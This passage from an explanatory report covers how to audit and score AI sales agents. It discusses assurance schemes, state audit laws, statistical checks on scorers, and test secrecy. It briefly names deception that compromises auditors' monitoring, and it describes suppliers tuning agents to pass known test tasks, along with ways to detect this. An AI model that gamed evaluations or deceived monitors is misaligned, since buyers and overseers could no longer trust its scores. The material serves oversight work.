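Lenders can compare credit scores from different bureaus by counting defaults. If 2 per cent of borrowers with a score of 700 from one bureau default, and 4 per cent of those with a 700 from another do, the second bureau is more generous. This works because lenders broadly agree on what a default is and find out when one happens.

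Agents have no common outcome like this. The supplier's agent could deliver late, misquote its stock, exceed its authority or leak a budget, and each buyer would rank these failures differently. Issuers could agree on a narrow outcome that every buyer can observe, such as delivery by the promised date, and check their scores against that. They would still need tests to score confidentiality, because buyers rarely discover a leak.

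### How much assurance does an assessment give?

Some schemes grade an assessment by how much of it an outsider has checked. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched one, STAR for AI, in October 2025. At Level 1, an organisation answers a questionnaire about the security controls around its AI service and publishes the answers in a registry. It can also submit them to the Alliance's automated grader, Valid-AI-ted, which awards a badge for a passing score.

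Level 2 of STAR for AI requires an outside assessment. When it launched in November 2025, it relied on certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the current programme, which also offers a route for organisations certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard.

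The badge adds less assurance than it may seem to. An earlier version of Valid-AI-ted graded cloud providers, and THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that members could submit assessments without limit, while non-members paid $595 and could resubmit up to ten times. The tool also pointed out gaps. An organisation could close a gap by improving either the control or its description, and a grader that reads only the questionnaire can't distinguish the two.

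STAR for AI covers an organisation's controls over its AI service. A Level 2 listing might show that the hardware supplier manages security well, but it wouldn't show how often the supplier's agent misquotes its stock.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape it | Rough cost |
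|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, from outside, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems without their safeguards, training logs, incident records and staff | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model's internal workings, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
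| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The hardware as well, with unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 mainly covers one AI system, and the higher levels increasingly cover the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

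The independence rules also become stricter. At AAL-2, auditors need several sources of revenue, and staff who move between auditor and developer must observe a waiting period. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay.

An AAL describes how confident the auditor is, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a trust tier. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a buyer needs both the level and the finding. The buyer also needs separate evidence about the hardware supplier's agent, because an audit of the company that made the model doesn't cover the supplier's instructions, tools or stock system.

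### What the law requires

Illinois will require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each developer must hire an auditor to check whether it complies with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, such as writing and following a safety framework. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

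The Act addresses most of the four tests. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't suppress a bad result. But the developer makes the redactions, and they also appear in the copy it sends to the state.

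The Act doesn't protect the auditor's prospects of being rehired. Its audit also wouldn't help much with a server order, because it covers how a company manages catastrophic risks, not how a particular agent treats its customers. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California state agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or have interests likely to impair their independence, but they may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit.

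An individual auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final text doesn't. The auditor must give its report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but it must state that registration isn't an endorsement. A listing therefore works like an identity tier, because a buyer can use it to identify the auditor but not to judge the quality of the auditor's work.

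California's governor has also signed SB 813. The law establishes a framework for independently assessing AI systems' potential safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

### How to check a scorer

Outsiders checking a scorer can start with its methods. Hood recommends, but doesn't require, that issuers publish their formula, the weight of each dimension and how often they update scores. California's registered auditors will have to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their procedures, though they may redact trade secrets. A published method lets a buyer spot bad rules, such as counting every unanswered notification as a success, but it doesn't show whether the scorer followed its own rules.

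A second scorer can check the first by grading a random sample of the same traces blind, without seeing the supplier's name or the original grades. If it checks 300 negotiations that the first scorer passed and finds no missed violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the passes contain a violation the second scorer would have caught.

Hiding the agents' names from the second scorer also exposes favouritism. If paying clients' grades fall further than other agents' when the second scorer regrades the traces, the first scorer has probably been lenient towards its clients. But the second scorer can't detect a biased choice of tasks by grading old traces, so it should also run some tasks of its own.

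Two scorers can agree on most runs and still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose each of them flags 50 of 1,000 negotiations, but only 10 of the flags coincide. They agree on the 10 negotiations that both flagged and the 910 that neither did, or 92 per cent. Two scorers who flagged 5 per cent of runs at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

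κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The overlap also lets us estimate how many violations both scorers missed. Suppose people confirm that every flag is correct, and assume that the scorers miss violations independently of each other. Each scorer found 10 of the other's 50 violations, which suggests that each catches about a fifth of all violations. About 250 negotiations would then contain a violation, of which the two scorers together found only 90.

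Two scorers can agree closely and both be wrong. LLM judges built on the same model, for example, may miss the same problems. A buyer learns more when the scorers use different methods, such as one reading traces and the other placing real orders.

The most direct check on a scorer is whether agents in a high tier later cause fewer incidents than those in lower tiers. Edelman used a similar comparison to show that websites with a privacy seal behaved worse than sites without one. But an agent's tier affects how buyers use it, which can distort the comparison.

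| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in which the agent makes a serious error | 3% | 1% |
| Errors that a person catches before the order goes out | 80% | None, because the agent acts alone |
| Orders that end in an incident | 0.6% | 1% |

The agents in the high tier make a third as many errors but cause more incidents, because nobody reviews their orders. The scorer should therefore count the errors that reviewers catch as well as those that reach customers, and compare orders of similar size and difficulty. The scorer also can't learn whether it was right to refuse an agent unless somebody gives that agent work, so buyers could try out a few refused agents on small orders.

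Comparing incident rates between tiers requires many orders. If incidents occur in 0.5 per cent of orders in one tier and 1 per cent in another, a scorer needs about 4,700 orders from each tier to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A new scheme might take years to collect that many, so it has to rely on re-scoring at first.

Somebody also needs the power to act on bad results. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit. That body could be lenient too, so it should publish enough about later incidents for buyers to check the tiers for themselves.

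### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Few suppliers could afford a $300,000 audit, but testing a sales agent should cost much less than auditing a leading AI developer. If each test negotiation costs $5 to run and review, 299 of them would cost about $1,500. Split among 500 buyers, that would be $3 each, but once the score is public, each buyer would rather let the others pay. Scorers therefore have a reason to charge suppliers, despite the conflict of interest. A levy on every supplier in a marketplace would fund the scoring without letting any supplier choose its scorer.

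Supervising the scorers also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the state's auditor register. The final law allows the agency to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. High fees may drive out small auditors, which would leave companies with fewer to choose from and make each auditor harder to replace.

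Suppliers may also object that traces contain customers' details and prices, and that an agent's instructions are trade secrets. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem by showing sensitive files only to a small, separate team that takes no part in related business decisions. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on site.

Technical protection for secrets is less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

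Publishing the tests would let buyers inspect them, but it would also let suppliers train their agents to pass. A scorer can largely prevent such training by publishing its rules and some sample tasks while keeping the live tasks secret. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can't observe the tests. Hiding the tests is harder with the hardware supplier's agent, because it runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can record every message.

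Secret tasks become less useful with each test because the supplier can keep the ones it sees. If a scorer draws 300 tasks at random from a pool of 3,000 for each test, a supplier that keeps them all will already have seen about 41 per cent of the tasks in the sixth test. The scorer can retire tasks after use and publish them, so that buyers can judge whether they were fair. It can also compare the agent's results on published and unpublished tasks of similar difficulty. If the agent leaks none of the budgets in the published tasks but 5 per cent of those in the unpublished tasks, the supplier has probably tuned it to the test, and the scorer should base the tier only on the unpublished tasks.
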